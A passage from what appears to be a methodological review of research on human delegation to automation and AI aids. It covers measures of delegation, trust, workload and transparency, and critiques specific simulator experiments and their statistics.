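Each participant played three ten-minute scenarios, and the agent became more capable each time:

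- **Low capability:** the agent accepted one refilling task per message and could only acknowledge it.
- **Medium capability:** the agent accepted two tasks per message and warned the participant when a truck was low on water.
- **High capability:** the agent accepted three tasks per message and offered to do further refills, which the participant could approve by typing "y".

The median number of messages barely changed across the three scenarios (14, 15 and 15), while the median number of tasks handed off rose from 14 in the first to 20.5 in the third. Brown and colleagues found that participants handed off significantly more tasks in the second and third scenarios than in the first, but found no significant difference between the second and third. Their test statistic for the overall difference is 49.7, which cannot be right because the maximum for 20 people and three conditions is 40.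 The medians are therefore safer evidence than the reported significance.

With a more capable agent, participants delegated almost 50% more tasks but sent about the same number of messages, so counting only messages would miss the difference. They seem to have put more into each request. This fits the cost-benefit rule, under which bundling tasks makes delegation more worthwhile.

However, the number of tasks handed off does not account for how many tasks there were to delegate. A participant who moves more fire trucks into action needs more refills, so the number can rise even if the participant delegates the same share of refills. Because each message could hand off only one task, participants in the first scenario also had to type more messages to delegate more tasks.

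Practice could also explain the rise. All participants worked with the three levels of capability in the same order, on the same map rotated by 90 degrees. Brown and colleagues chose this order because they feared that people would behave incoherently if a less capable agent followed a more capable one. They acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of capability and learning. The number of messages stayed steady, which suggests that participants did not simply learn to send requests faster, but they may have learned which refills to request together.

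Handing off more tasks did not clearly reduce workload. Participants rated their workload from 1 to 100 every minute. Among the first ten participants, ratings tended to fall from one scenario to the next, but only 40% of this group noticed a second fire that the agent reported in the chat. Those who missed it thought they had little left to do and gave low ratings. For the other ten, the experimenter pointed out the chat if they missed the report. Their median ratings were 60, 67.5 and 50, with no significant difference between scenarios. Neither the NASA-TLX nor heart rate showed a significant difference. Even a clear fall in workload would have been hard to interpret, because practice could also have made the game easier.

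### First handoffs and people who never delegate

Time to first handoff is undefined for people who never delegate, so the mean leaves them out. Suppose ten people work for 30 minutes, and four of them first delegate after 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes. The mean is 5 minutes. If a better display also persuades two of the others to delegate, both after 20 minutes, the mean rises to 10 minutes. This suggests that the display made people slower to delegate, even though nobody delegated later than before.

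Researchers who measure the time to first handoff can use survival analysis to include people who never delegate. Medical researchers use it to study the time until an event such as death or relapse. If someone has not delegated by the end of a 30-minute session, researchers record that person's time to first handoff as longer than 30 minutes. They can also report the share of people who have delegated by each minute.

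The share of people who ever delegate is calculated over all participants, but it depends on the length of the experiment. If each person has a 2% chance of delegating on every trial, and each handoff lasts for one trial, about 18% of people will delegate at least once in 10 trials and about 70% in 60 trials, even though their willingness to delegate is the same. Someone who delegates once out of curiosity also counts as much as someone who delegates constantly.

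This share is still useful alongside the delegation rate. An overall rate of 10% could mean that everyone delegates one task in ten, or that one person in ten delegates everything and the others nothing. A designer might look at which tasks people delegate in the first case, and at why most people never delegate in the second.

### Intended delegation

Some researchers ask people whether they would delegate. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 students answered questions about short videos and then inspected answers presented as coming from an AI. After each one, students chose what they would do if they had to summarise a similar video: reject the AI's help, use it but check the output independently, or delegate fully.

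Students chose full delegation in 48 of 392 trials (12.2%), independent checking of the output in 230 (58.7%) and rejection in 114 (29.1%). Counting checking as delegation would raise the rate to 71%, but a person who checks the output independently keeps the decision, so 12% is the better measure of willingness to delegate. The students were only stating an intention, however. They did not hand over any task, and their choices had no effect on their time, effort or results.

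Chiatti and colleagues propose recording what people do during a task instead of giving each task a single label. Researchers would log how much of the task people hand over, how they check the automation's work, and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. For example, someone answering a question about a video might ask an AI to draft the whole answer, check one part of the video, and then rewrite the ending of the answer by hand. Chiatti and colleagues have not yet tried this method.

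### Judging whether delegation was appropriate

A delegation rate cannot show whether people delegated the right tasks. Suppose Dina and Eli each have 100 tasks. The automation would do 50 of them better, and they would do the other 50 better themselves. If Dina delegates the 50 tasks that the automation would do better and Eli delegates the other 50, both have a delegation rate of 50%.

| | Person delegated the task | Person kept the task |
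|---|---|---|
| **Automation would do better** | Appropriate delegation (Dina 45, Eli 25) | Disuse (Dina 5, Eli 25) |
| **Person would do better** | Misuse (Dina 5, Eli 25) | Appropriate retention (Dina 45, Eli 25) |

Dina made the right choice on 90 tasks and Eli on 50, which is no better than tossing a coin. Of the 50 tasks each of them delegated, Dina was right to delegate 45 (90%) and Eli 25 (50%).

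The share of delegated tasks that suited automation doesn't account for suitable tasks that people kept. Someone who delegated one well-chosen task and kept 49 others that the automation would have done better would score 100%. Researchers therefore also need the share of suitable tasks that people delegated, which here would be 1/50, or 2%. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that delegate work to other agents, similarly has separate rates for missed opportunities to delegate and for unnecessary delegation.

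Eli delegated the right number of tasks but chose them badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between the loss people incur by following an AI's advice too often or too rarely and the loss they incur by failing to tell cases apart. Someone who delegates too little might need a quicker handover, while Eli needs better information about which tasks suit the automation.

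To fill in the table, researchers have to decide what "better" means. If they compare only accuracy and leave out the other terms of the cost-benefit rule, they will count some sensible choices as disuse.

The outcome of each choice is a limited measure of how well operators delegate, because on many tasks the operator and the automation would both succeed or both fail. If an operator is 80% accurate, the automation is 90% accurate, and their errors are independent, both will be right on 72% of tasks and both wrong on 2%. The choice affects success on only the remaining 26%.

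### Finding out who would have done better

Usually only one party does each task, so researchers have to estimate how the other would have done. They can ask people for their own answer before showing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis's *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, 20 of which used a procedure with several steps, typically with the person answering first. The first answer shows what the person would have done alone. The rate of agreement with the AI does not show this, because someone who agrees with a correct AI may have followed its advice or may have already known the answer.

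*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses four measures based on this procedure:

- **Agreement fraction:** the share of all final decisions that match the AI's.
- **Switch fraction:** the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
- **Relative AI reliance:** the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
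- **Relative self-reliance:** the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance measure how people use advice, much as the two-by-two table measures how they delegate. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), researchers have variously described a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one as "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance".

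All four measure compliance, not delegation, because people who have already answered can no longer save effort by handing the task over. To study delegation, researchers can have people do similar tasks by hand in a separate session and use the results to estimate how they would have done on the tasks they delegated. People can then still save effort by delegating, but the estimate is an average for each kind of task, and people may do worse when they are busier than they were in the separate session.

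Gor and colleagues instead estimated how many points a trivia team would have scored if it had muted an AI teammate earlier, later or not at all. They compared each decision with the best one in hindsight. Teams muted at the best moment in 9% of cases, too late in 73% and too early in 18%. Yet eight of the nine teams scored more on average than they would have by never muting, and captured 79% of the possible gain. The teams did well on points despite their poor timing, presumably because many of the mistimed decisions lost few points.

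Even these estimates are uncertain. When an AI teammate answered early and wrongly, Gor and colleagues could not know whether a human teammate would later have answered correctly. They also left out the bonus questions that a team earned by answering correctly. A correct answer was worth 10 points and the bonus up to 30 more, so including the bonuses could change the best moment for muting.

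## Simulator experiments on workload, reliability and self-confidence

Designers often provide automation so that operators can use it when they get busy. Under the cost-benefit rule, busier operators should delegate more as long as the handover doesn't become too demanding. In experiments that let people choose whether to delegate, a heavier workload sometimes increased delegation and sometimes had no measurable effect.

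Experimenters impose workload in two ways. They can increase the difficulty of the task that automation could take over, which mostly affects how much better the automation would do it than the person. Or they can add to the work that the person has to keep, which mostly affects how much the attention freed by delegating is worth. Felt workload, which is what people report, may rise much less than imposed workload. Delegating then changes the workload again, because it takes work away but may add monitoring.

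### Imposed workload

Riley had students classify characters as letters or numbers while correcting the random movements of a marker. They could leave the classifying to automation that was either 50% or 90% correct. According to *Lessons lost nothing can go wrong automation induced complacency* (2021), 35% of the students used the automation under normal conditions and 50% under high workload.

In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) instead says Riley found no effect of task difficulty. Both descriptions could be right if the rise was too small to rule out chance. With 30 students in each condition, for example, a gap of 15 percentage points or more would turn up about a quarter of the time even if workload had no effect. Patton also points out that Riley varied many things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any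 one.

Patton ran three experiments with larger samples. In each, people chose whether to switch on an aid that advised them. Switching it on delegated some of the monitoring or analysis, but people still decided and acted themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about delegation.

In the first experiment, about 150 students dispatched trucks as they filled up and matched package codes at the same time. The aid displayed the word "DISPATCH" when it judged a truck to be full, and it was correct for 13 in 15 trucks. Patton raised the load by making the codes harder to tell apart, which reduced correct matches from 93% to 81%. The extra load therefore fell entirely on the task that students could not delegate. Students chose the aid 60% of the time under one load and 55% under the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they hardly felt the extra load, rating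 their workload only 0.22 points higher on a five-point scale.

In the second experiment, 50 people recruited online steered a ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 others and had to work out which one was hunting or shadowing them. They could switch on an aid that highlighted suspicious ships, and did so in 52% of trials with five ships and 63% of trials with 20. Use of the aid did not differ significantly across the four numbers of ships, but it did in a separate test of only five against 20 (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence, because running another test after a non-significant result makes a chance finding more likely. The aid also performed worse with more ships, which may have limited any increase in its use. By the end of a trial, it was highlighting the hostile ship 89% of the time with five ships but only 62% with 20.

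The third experiment is the best evidence that load matters. In it, 86 people did the same task with 2, 15 and 28 ships.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Difficulty rating without the aid (1 to 5) | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Share of trials with the aid switched on | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |

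People switched the aid on far more often with 15 ships than with two. Use rose again with 28 ships, but that rise could easily be chance, and use with 15 ships was already too high to rise much further.

However, the other ships moved only when the player's ship did, so adding ships made the task harder without putting people under time pressure. The experiment therefore shows that people accept more help with a harder task, but not that they delegate more when other work is overwhelming them, which is the situation designers usually have in mind.

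There is little evidence on whether operators delegate more when tasks are harder. According to Patton, *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation* (Harris, Hancock and colleagues, 1995) found no effect of difficulty on the choice to use automation, but the study had only ten participants. Ranes and colleagues found that army aviators used automation about equally in two load conditions. These conditions differed mainly in the order of easy and hard stretches, so the result is weak evidence about whether aviators delegate more in the hard ones.

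### Felt workload and the direction of cause

A correlation between people's workload ratings and how much they delegate can't show that feeling busy makes people delegate, because delegating also changes how busy they feel. Harris and colleagues gave people a tracking task, a resource management task and several monitoring tasks. People reported lower workload when automation did the tracking than when they did it by hand, although their fatigue increased equally in both cases.

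Suppose an operator has equal numbers of easy and hard trials, and delegates 20% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. If they keep the task, they rate their workload 40 out of 100 on easy trials and 70 on hard ones. Their average rating across the trials they keep is therefore 46. Their average across the trials they delegate depends on how much relief delegating brings:

| Relief from delegating (points) | Average rating when delegating | Average rating when keeping the task |
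|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 | 46 |
| 18 | 46 | 46 |
| 30 | 34 | 46 |

In all three rows, the operator is four times as likely to delegate a hard trial as an easy one. But a researcher who had only the ratings would conclude from the first row that busy operators delegate more, from the second that workload makes no difference, and from the third that busy operators delegate less.

Delegating can also raise perceived workload if the operator has to watch the automation closely. The two can also rise together without either causing the other. For example, an operator with little confidence in their own ability may find every task demanding and also prefer to leave it to a machine.

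Ranes and colleagues found that aviators accepted more prompts when they rated their workload higher, but this finding is open to the same doubts. Prompts appeared only after performance had dropped, and accepting one may have changed the workload rating.

Patton tried to avoid the problem by changing how difficult the ship task felt but not how difficult it was. Before everyone did the task with 15 ships, half the participants did it with two ships and half with 28. Patton expected 15 ships to seem harder to people who had just seen two. But the two groups rated 15 ships about equally difficult and used the aid about equally often, so the experiment couldn't show whether felt difficulty alone affects use of the aid.

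Patton nevertheless concludes that perceived workload influenced the use of the aid, since both rose with the number of ships. But accuracy fell at the same time, so people may have been reacting to their mistakes. Patton also found almost no correlation between difficulty ratings and aid use (−0.009).

Measuring workload before the event being studied avoids some of these problems. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a study of forced returns to manual control. In the study, 204 students managed simulated air traffic with automation that either resolved conflicts between aircraft or highlighted possible ones, and they rated their workload every three minutes. The automation missed six of the 30 conflicts, on average about three minutes after a rating. Students caught fewer of the missed conflicts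 when their last two workload ratings had been above their own average.

The missed conflict can't have caused ratings that came before it. Comparing each student with their own average also rules out lasting differences between students, such as skill, as an explanation. But a busy spell of several minutes could have both raised the ratings and made the conflict harder to spot.

Researchers could adapt this design to voluntary delegation. They would vary the load at random and collect a rating before each opportunity to delegate. On randomly chosen trials, they would also impose the handoff to measure how much it reduces workload. This would separate the effect of load on delegation from the effect of delegation on workload.

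### Reliability

Operators should delegate more to automation that is more reliable, but experiments don't always find that they do. Patton reports that Chavaillaz, Wastell and Sauer (2016) found that reliability did not affect which level of automation people chose, even though one of the levels was no automation. Ranes and colleagues found no significant difference in use between automation with 70% and 90% reliability. But in a 2003 experiment by de Vries and colleagues, also described by Patton, people used an automated route planner more when it was more reliable.

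Failures don't always discourage people from using automation either. In Riley's first experiments, the share of students using the automation did not fall after it failed. In a later experiment with pilots, one third kept using it throughout the failure, according to *Lessons lost nothing can go wrong automation induced complacency*.

One reason may be that people can't easily tell how reliable automation is after using it briefly. Automation that is 70% reliable has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine of ten cases right. An operator who has seen only those ten cases could easily think it is 90% reliable, especially while busy with other tasks.

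Reliability had a much clearer effect in an experiment where people could see the automation's performance from moment to moment. *Delegation of a task to a partner* (Maehigashi, Miwa and Kojima, 2018) used the line-following task that Morita and colleagues later modelled. Students could steer the marker themselves or let a partner steer it. They went through the 25 combinations of capability in random order, without knowing the settings, which ranged from 30 to 70 for each mode.

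The partner was always a computer program. Maehigashi and colleagues told 20 of the students this, and told 21 others that their partner was another participant in the room. They analysed the data of 20 students in each group. Their measure was the percentage of time that the partner did the steering, which is reliance in the sense used here. The equations they fitted to the results give the following percentages:

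| Capability of partner and student | Told that the partner was a system | Told that the partner was human |
|---|---|---|
| Partner 70, student 30 | 79% | 75% |
| Both 50 | 42% | 51% |
| Partner 30, student 70 | 12% | 27% |

The experimenters set both capabilities and varied them in random order, so the differences between rows are good evidence that students left more of the steering to the partner because the partner steered better or because they themselves steered worse. Students with a much better automated partner still steered about a fifth of the time. They probably spent some of that time finding out which mode was better, since each trial had new settings.

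The experiment also shows why it matters how much better or worse the automation is than the operator. A partner with a capability of 50 is worth using if the student's own capability is 30, but not if it is 70. Varying only the automation's reliability may have little effect if most participants are much better or much worse than the automation at every setting.

### Trust and self-confidence

Changes in reliability can affect delegation only by changing what the operator believes about the automation. Maehigashi and colleagues report that in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with the simulated pasteurisation plant, operators' trust and the share of the work they left to automatic control both fell after a fault, then rose gradually once the automation was working again. This fits the idea that trust drives delegation, but the fault could also have affected the two separately, since operators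 had a good reason to take over from a faulty controller regardless of how much they trusted it.

Lee ran four experiments with the plant for his thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, Lee's time-series model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. The third gave similar results with different faults and showed that operators' individual biases for or against automatic control matched their general attitudes to automation.

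The percentages reflect more than trust and self-confidence, because the model also includes each operator's bias and previous use of automatic control. Operators tend to stay in one mode, so their last choice predicts their next one well, even if trust has no effect.

In Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked automation more often when they didn't trust it. This suggests a second way for trust to affect delegation. Operators who distrust the automation expect less from it and also spend more attention monitoring it, so they gain less by handing the task over.

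The relationship was much weaker in Patton's experiments. In the third, use of the aid had a correlation of only 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence, which accounted for about 10% of the variance in use. Use was more strongly correlated with self-confidence (−0.28) than with trust (0.12). In the first experiment, too, self-confidence was highest among students who never chose the aid, lower among those who chose it once, and lowest among those who chose it both times. Trust was lower among those who never chose the aid, but did not differ between the other two groups.

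Students rated their trust and self-confidence after choosing whether to use the aid. Those who had just used it had seen more of what it could do, while those who had just worked alone had more practice working without it. The choice may therefore have affected their trust and self-confidence, as well as being affected by them.

Other evidence also suggests a modest role for trust. Patton's review of earlier studies found only a small average correlation between trust and dependence on automation, which included both using it and agreeing with its advice. Ranes and colleagues found that trust did not predict delegation among the aviators they studied.

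The link between trust and delegation may also depend on whether people think they are working with a machine. Among the students whom Maehigashi and colleagues told that their partner was a system, those who trusted it more also left more of the steering to it (correlation 0.52). Among those who believed their partner was human, the correlation was 0.14 and not significant. Maehigashi and colleagues conclude that trust is related to delegation only when the partner is a system.

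That conclusion goes further than the data allow. With 20 students per group, a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true one from about −0.3 to 0.55, which includes the 0.52 found in the other group. The difference between the two correlations is not statistically significant. Delegation also varied much less among students in the human group, which tends to weaken any correlation.

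There is better evidence that the two groups of students followed different rules. When students were better at steering than their partner, those who believed it was human delegated significantly more. They delegated 51% of the time on average, compared with 42% in the system group. Three of them wrote that they had tried to split the time equally, but nobody in the system group wrote this. People may feel that they should share the work fairly with a human partner, or that a human shares responsibility for the result. If so, findings about how people delegate to colleagues may not apply to automation.

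### Why a heavier load sometimes makes no difference

The overhead of handing over a task is the obvious explanation when busy people fail to delegate. In Kirlik's helicopter simulation, for example, engaging the autopilot to free the operator for typing took about as long as the typing itself. Hancock mentions such overhead whenever an operator takes up manual control, gives it up or resumes it, and considers it a problem for any long-term strategy of switching back and forth.

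Training may make it easier to switch between manual and automatic control. In the experiments of Harris and colleagues, people with seven hours of training switched between manual and automatic tracking when they had the choice, and did better than with either mode alone. Patton adds that they switched more than people who were new to the task, partly because switching took them less mental effort. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), by contrast, operators did better with a fixed level of automation than when they could choose one. The tasks differed in other ways, but the option to delegate seems more useful to people who have practised using it.

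But the effort of handing over a task can't explain the result of Patton's first experiment. Students chose whether to have the aid before each block began, when they had no trucks to dispatch or packages to match. Their choice held for the whole block, so they didn't have to interrupt their work to switch the aid on.

Low reliability could explain a weak effect in Riley's experiment. Automation that chooses correctly between letter and number only half the time is no better than guessing, so even an overloaded student has little reason to use it. Suppose a heavier load raised use from 50% to 80% when the automation was 90% correct, but left it at 20% when the automation was 50% correct. With equal numbers of students in each condition, overall use would rise only from 35% to 50%, the figures reported for Riley's students. The separate rates are invented, but they show how averaging over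 good and bad automation can halve the apparent effect. This explanation doesn't work for Patton's students either, because their aid was equally reliable under both loads.

A third possibility is that operators commit early. Bliss, Harden and Dischinger (2013) studied task shedding under time pressure, and many of the people who shed a task did so at once. Someone who has handed over a task at the start can't hand it over again when the load rises. Patton reports that Chavaillaz and colleagues also found that people tend to pick one level of automation and stay with it. If most participants behave like this, the share of time automated will be much the same in busy and quiet periods, and a researcher may conclude that load has no effect.

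But workload may be why they delegated early. In the earlier worked example of the cost-benefit rule, handing over the task subtracted 0.5 points when workload was low and 1.5 when it was high, so an operator who expects to be busy later can save a point by delegating before then. To test this, an experimenter could warn only some participants that a busy period is coming and compare how soon each group first delegates. Returning the task to participants at intervals, as Lehman did after every five images, would also help, so that one early decision doesn't determine who does the task for the whole session.

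People don't always stay with what they did first, though. In Patton's first experiment, students who had started without the aid were more likely to choose it later than those who had started with it. Patton suggests that the students who started without it could see more clearly what it added. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025), participants in a ship-tracking task first had to use an aid heavily. When they could then decide for themselves, they used it less than the training had required but still did better than they had without it.

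None of these three explanations fits Patton's first experiment well. A better explanation is that the students didn't realise how much the heavier load affected them. They dispatched 57% of trucks on time under the heavier load and 63% under the lighter one, but their confidence in doing the task unaided barely changed. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025) also mentions misjudged difficulty as a possible reason for poor choices about when to use automation.

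Telling people how they are doing may not be enough to correct this. In Patton's second experiment, people learned after every trial whether their answer was right, yet those who did worst without the aid were no more likely to switch it on (correlation 0.007). Students in the line-following task did respond to changes in their own ability. They saw the marker leave the line as soon as they steered badly and could switch to the partner and see within seconds whether it did better.

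## Simulator experiments on showing the automation's reasoning

Operators who misjudge automation might delegate more sensibly if they could see its reasoning. Researchers have tested many displays that show this reasoning, but they usually ask people to accept or reject advice, which measures compliance rather than delegation. In Lehman's tank search experiment and an experiment with US Army aviators, participants could also hand a task over to the automation.

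### Explanations in the tank search

Lehman expected students with the 90% reliable aid to delegate more when they saw its reasoning, and students with the 60% reliable aid to delegate less. Each student did four blocks with only the aid's judgement, four with two lines of explanation added, and four with four lines added. To measure trust, Lehman had students rate six statements about the aid from 1 to 12 after each block.

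Trust averaged 9.49 among the 31 students with the 90% aid and 6.92 among the 30 with the 60% aid, and the gap widened over the session. But neither reliability (p = 0.93) nor transparency (p = 0.65) detectably affected how often students delegated, and the results showed no sign of the combined effect Lehman had predicted. Only 26 of the 61 students ever delegated, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

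Students who trusted the aid more agreed with it more often (correlation 0.595), but they did not delegate significantly more often (0.143). With 61 students, the true correlation between trust and delegation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.11 to 0.38, so trust may still have had a modest effect on delegation.

The correlation between trust and agreement may also overstate the effect of trust. A student who judged every image perfectly would agree with the 60% aid on 60% of images and with the 90% aid on 90%, however much they trusted it. Because students trusted the 90% aid more, trust and agreement would rise together across the two groups even if neither affected the other.

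In a final questionnaire, 32 students reported using the aid's judgements, and some explained why they had not delegated the search. One wrote that delegating "felt like giving up". Another refused because lives were at risk, and reasoned that an aid with a 10% chance of failure would kill 10% of the people they wanted to protect. A few thought they were more accurate than the aid.

The argument about lives leaves out the students' own errors. Across both groups, students got about 79% of the images right, even though they could see the aid's judgement. Many students with the 90% aid would probably have made fewer errors by delegating, while those with the 60% aid were generally right to do the search themselves.

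Lehman's instructions may also have discouraged delegation. Students were told that their job was to decide whether a tank was present, that the task was sensitive and that accuracy was important. They earned course credit for taking part, so they had little to gain from using the attention freed by delegating to steer better.

Twenty-two students ran out of time on at least one image, and 14 of them on more than one. Pressing Delegate Task would have given them an answer with a 60% or 90% chance of being right. Lehman interprets the time-outs as a loss that students accepted to keep control. However, some may have been accidents, because the screen had no bar to show how much of the 15 seconds was left, and one student reported counting the seconds.

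Lehman suggests that the explanations had no effect because steering and searching left students little attention for reading them. One student reported scanning each quarter of the image for about three seconds, which left three seconds for everything else. But when Lehman later showed students four lines of explanation and asked which one had never appeared, 74% answered correctly, so most had probably read at least some of the text.

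Reading the text could not have helped the students much anyway, because its wording depended only on the aid's judgement and the level of transparency. With two lines of explanation, for example, every judgement of Tank Present came with the statement that traffic patterns resembled hostile movements, whether or not there was a tank, so students could not use the statement to tell right judgements from wrong ones. Under the cost-benefit rule, they had little reason to read the text, even with plenty of time.

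Across all twelve blocks, transparency had no significant effect on trust either (p = 0.59). Lehman also compared one later block from each condition and found that trust fell as the explanations got longer (p = 0.03). However, the block with four lines came seventh, the one with no explanation ninth, and the one with two lines eleventh. Trust tended to rise during the session, so it might have been lowest in the seventh block whatever the aid displayed.

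### A workload panel for Army aviators

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, asked 24 US Army aviators to do four simulated subtasks at once: watch warning lights, answer radio calls, steer a drifting marker and manage fuel. Automation could take over any of these and do it about as well as a novice or slightly better.

The system estimated workload from the combination of demands at each moment. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system either suggested automating a subtask, by turning that subtask's switch red, or automated it without asking. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the system either suggested that the aviator take a subtask back or returned it without asking. Each aviator spent ten minutes in each of four conditions, which paired voluntary or forced handoffs with a transparent or opaque display.

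The transparent display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a handoff. Aviators could also use the panel to change how the system made decisions, to some extent. With the opaque display, they had only the switches. The panel showed the reason for handing off a subtask, but not how well the automation was likely to do it. In Lyons's scheme, this is closer to robot-of-human transparency than to an explanation of the automation's own reasoning.

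The table gives the average results. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of some scores so that a higher number always meant more workload or more trust, but the table shows the original signs.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time automated | 6% | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| Workload rated afterwards (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
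| Workload rated during the task (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for monitoring the lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Only the voluntary columns record aviators' choices. The share of time automated averaged 15% with the opaque display and 9% with the transparent one, but the standard deviations were 28 and 20 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The large standard deviations also mean that a few aviators used automation far more than the rest. Vogl and colleagues found no significant effect of transparency on this measure, although their test included the forced blocks.

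In the forced blocks, the automation was on 14% of the time with the panel and 6% without it, a statistically significant difference. Pilots may have used the panel to change when the system took over. If so, the two displays differed in how much control they gave pilots as well as how much information they showed.

Vogl and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the transparent display increased workload. The p-value they cite (p = 0.002) comes from a test on ten measures combined, which can establish that the displays differed but not which was more demanding. Aviators' own ratings were almost the same with both displays, averaging 61.4 out of 100 with the opaque one and 61.0 with the transparent one.

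Only two of the ten measures, multitasking efficiency and monitoring of the lights, differed significantly between the displays when tested individually. With the signs of the reversed scores restored, aviators did better on both with the transparent display. Vogl and colleagues describe the opposite, perhaps because they read the reversed scores as the originals. Aviators' pupils also widened less with the transparent display, which would suggest less effort, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

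To measure comprehension, Vogl and colleagues froze the simulation and asked questions such as which subtasks had been automated in the previous round. Aviators averaged 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones. The difference is large, but that kind of question is easier for someone who has just switched the automation on. Comprehension was also somewhat better with the opaque display (0.78 against 0.70).

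Projection questions were about what would happen next. Vogl and colleagues report that aviators did better on these with the opaque display, but the averages show the reverse: 0.29 with the opaque display and 0.63 with the transparent one.

Aviators' trust ratings did not differ significantly between displays or kinds of handoff. Vogl and colleagues nevertheless conclude, mostly from where aviators looked, that voluntary handoffs increased trust. While the fuel subtask was automated, aviators spent about 13% of their viewing time on it with voluntary handoffs and 26% with forced ones. However, an aviator who trusts the automation may still look at a subtask because it has just been handed off unexpectedly.

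Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs and opaque displays as the default for demanding flights. The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger. Aviators understood more when handoffs were voluntary, and they averaged 69 on the radio task, compared with 44 when handoffs were forced. The case for opaque displays rests largely on a workload effect that seems to favor transparent displays instead.

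### Accepting and rejecting explained advice

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have tested explanations that can reveal an error in an automated adviser's advice. In their experiments, people choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. The vehicles differ in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. Conditions on the route, such as rain, change these factors, and the importance of each factor varies by mission. The adviser, called the Recommender, presents one vehicle as Plan A, and the person chooses Plan A or Plan B.

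With low transparency, people see how much weight the Recommender gives to each factor. With high transparency, they also see which vehicle it rates better on each factor, which route conditions it has included, and how much it has added or subtracted for those conditions. They can check this against the map, so a careful person can spot the mistake if a storm adds 14 minutes to the journey and the Recommender has added only 10. The person still makes every decision, so these experiments measure compliance.

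*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared high transparency with medium transparency, which showed the Recommender's final figures but not how it had calculated them. Three other experiments compared high with low transparency, one in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) and two in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how results changed with high transparency.

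| Experiment | People | Reliability | Accepting correct advice | Rejecting wrong advice | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | 193 | 65% or 90% | Rose from 88% to 94% | No significant change | Fell from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100 |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | 131 | 75% | Rose | No significant change | Fell slightly |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | 73 | 80% | Rose from 88% to 92% | No significant change | Not compared |
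| Tatasciore and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 80% | Rose | No significant change | No significant change |

In most of these experiments, high transparency made people more inclined to agree with the automation, which could partly explain why they accepted more of its correct advice. It can't be the whole explanation, because they would then also have rejected less of the wrong advice. In the 2024 experiment, a measure that separates the inclination to agree from the ability to tell right advice from wrong showed that this ability also improved.

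Since most of the advice is correct, accepting more of it can be useful even if people don't catch more errors. With an 80% reliable Recommender, accepting 92% of the correct advice instead of 88% raises overall accuracy by 3.2 percentage points if everything else stays the same.

Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments, including their own two. On average, high transparency helped people tell right advice from wrong and decide faster. It also lowered their perceived workload and increased their trust, but it did not help them reject wrong advice. All six experiments came from the same research group and used similar tasks, so the pooled result is weak evidence about other kinds of work. However, reviews and meta-analyses of other tasks have also linked transparency to more accurate use of automation, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*.

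People may need practice before transparency helps them. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, people who started with high transparency did no better in their first 50 missions than people who started with low transparency. In the last 50, those with high transparency were faster and better at telling right advice from wrong. Before these missions, they had watched a 25-minute training presentation and done 20 practice missions. Lehman's students trained for about five minutes, so they might not have learned to use even a more informative explanation.

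### Good and poor automation

An explanation should matter most when people would otherwise misjudge the automation's reliability. Gegoff and colleagues tested this by giving some people a Recommender that was 65% reliable and others one that was 90% reliable. With medium transparency, people handled correct advice less well when it came from the 65% Recommender, but with high transparency they handled it about equally well from both.

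Gegoff and colleagues conclude that high transparency prevented disuse of the poorer Recommender. But they counted a response as successful only if the person both chose Plan A and correctly said whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Someone who accepted the advice by choosing Plan A but overlooked a harmless error in the figures was counted as unsuccessful. The lower success rate may therefore partly reflect missed errors as well as rejection of correct advice.

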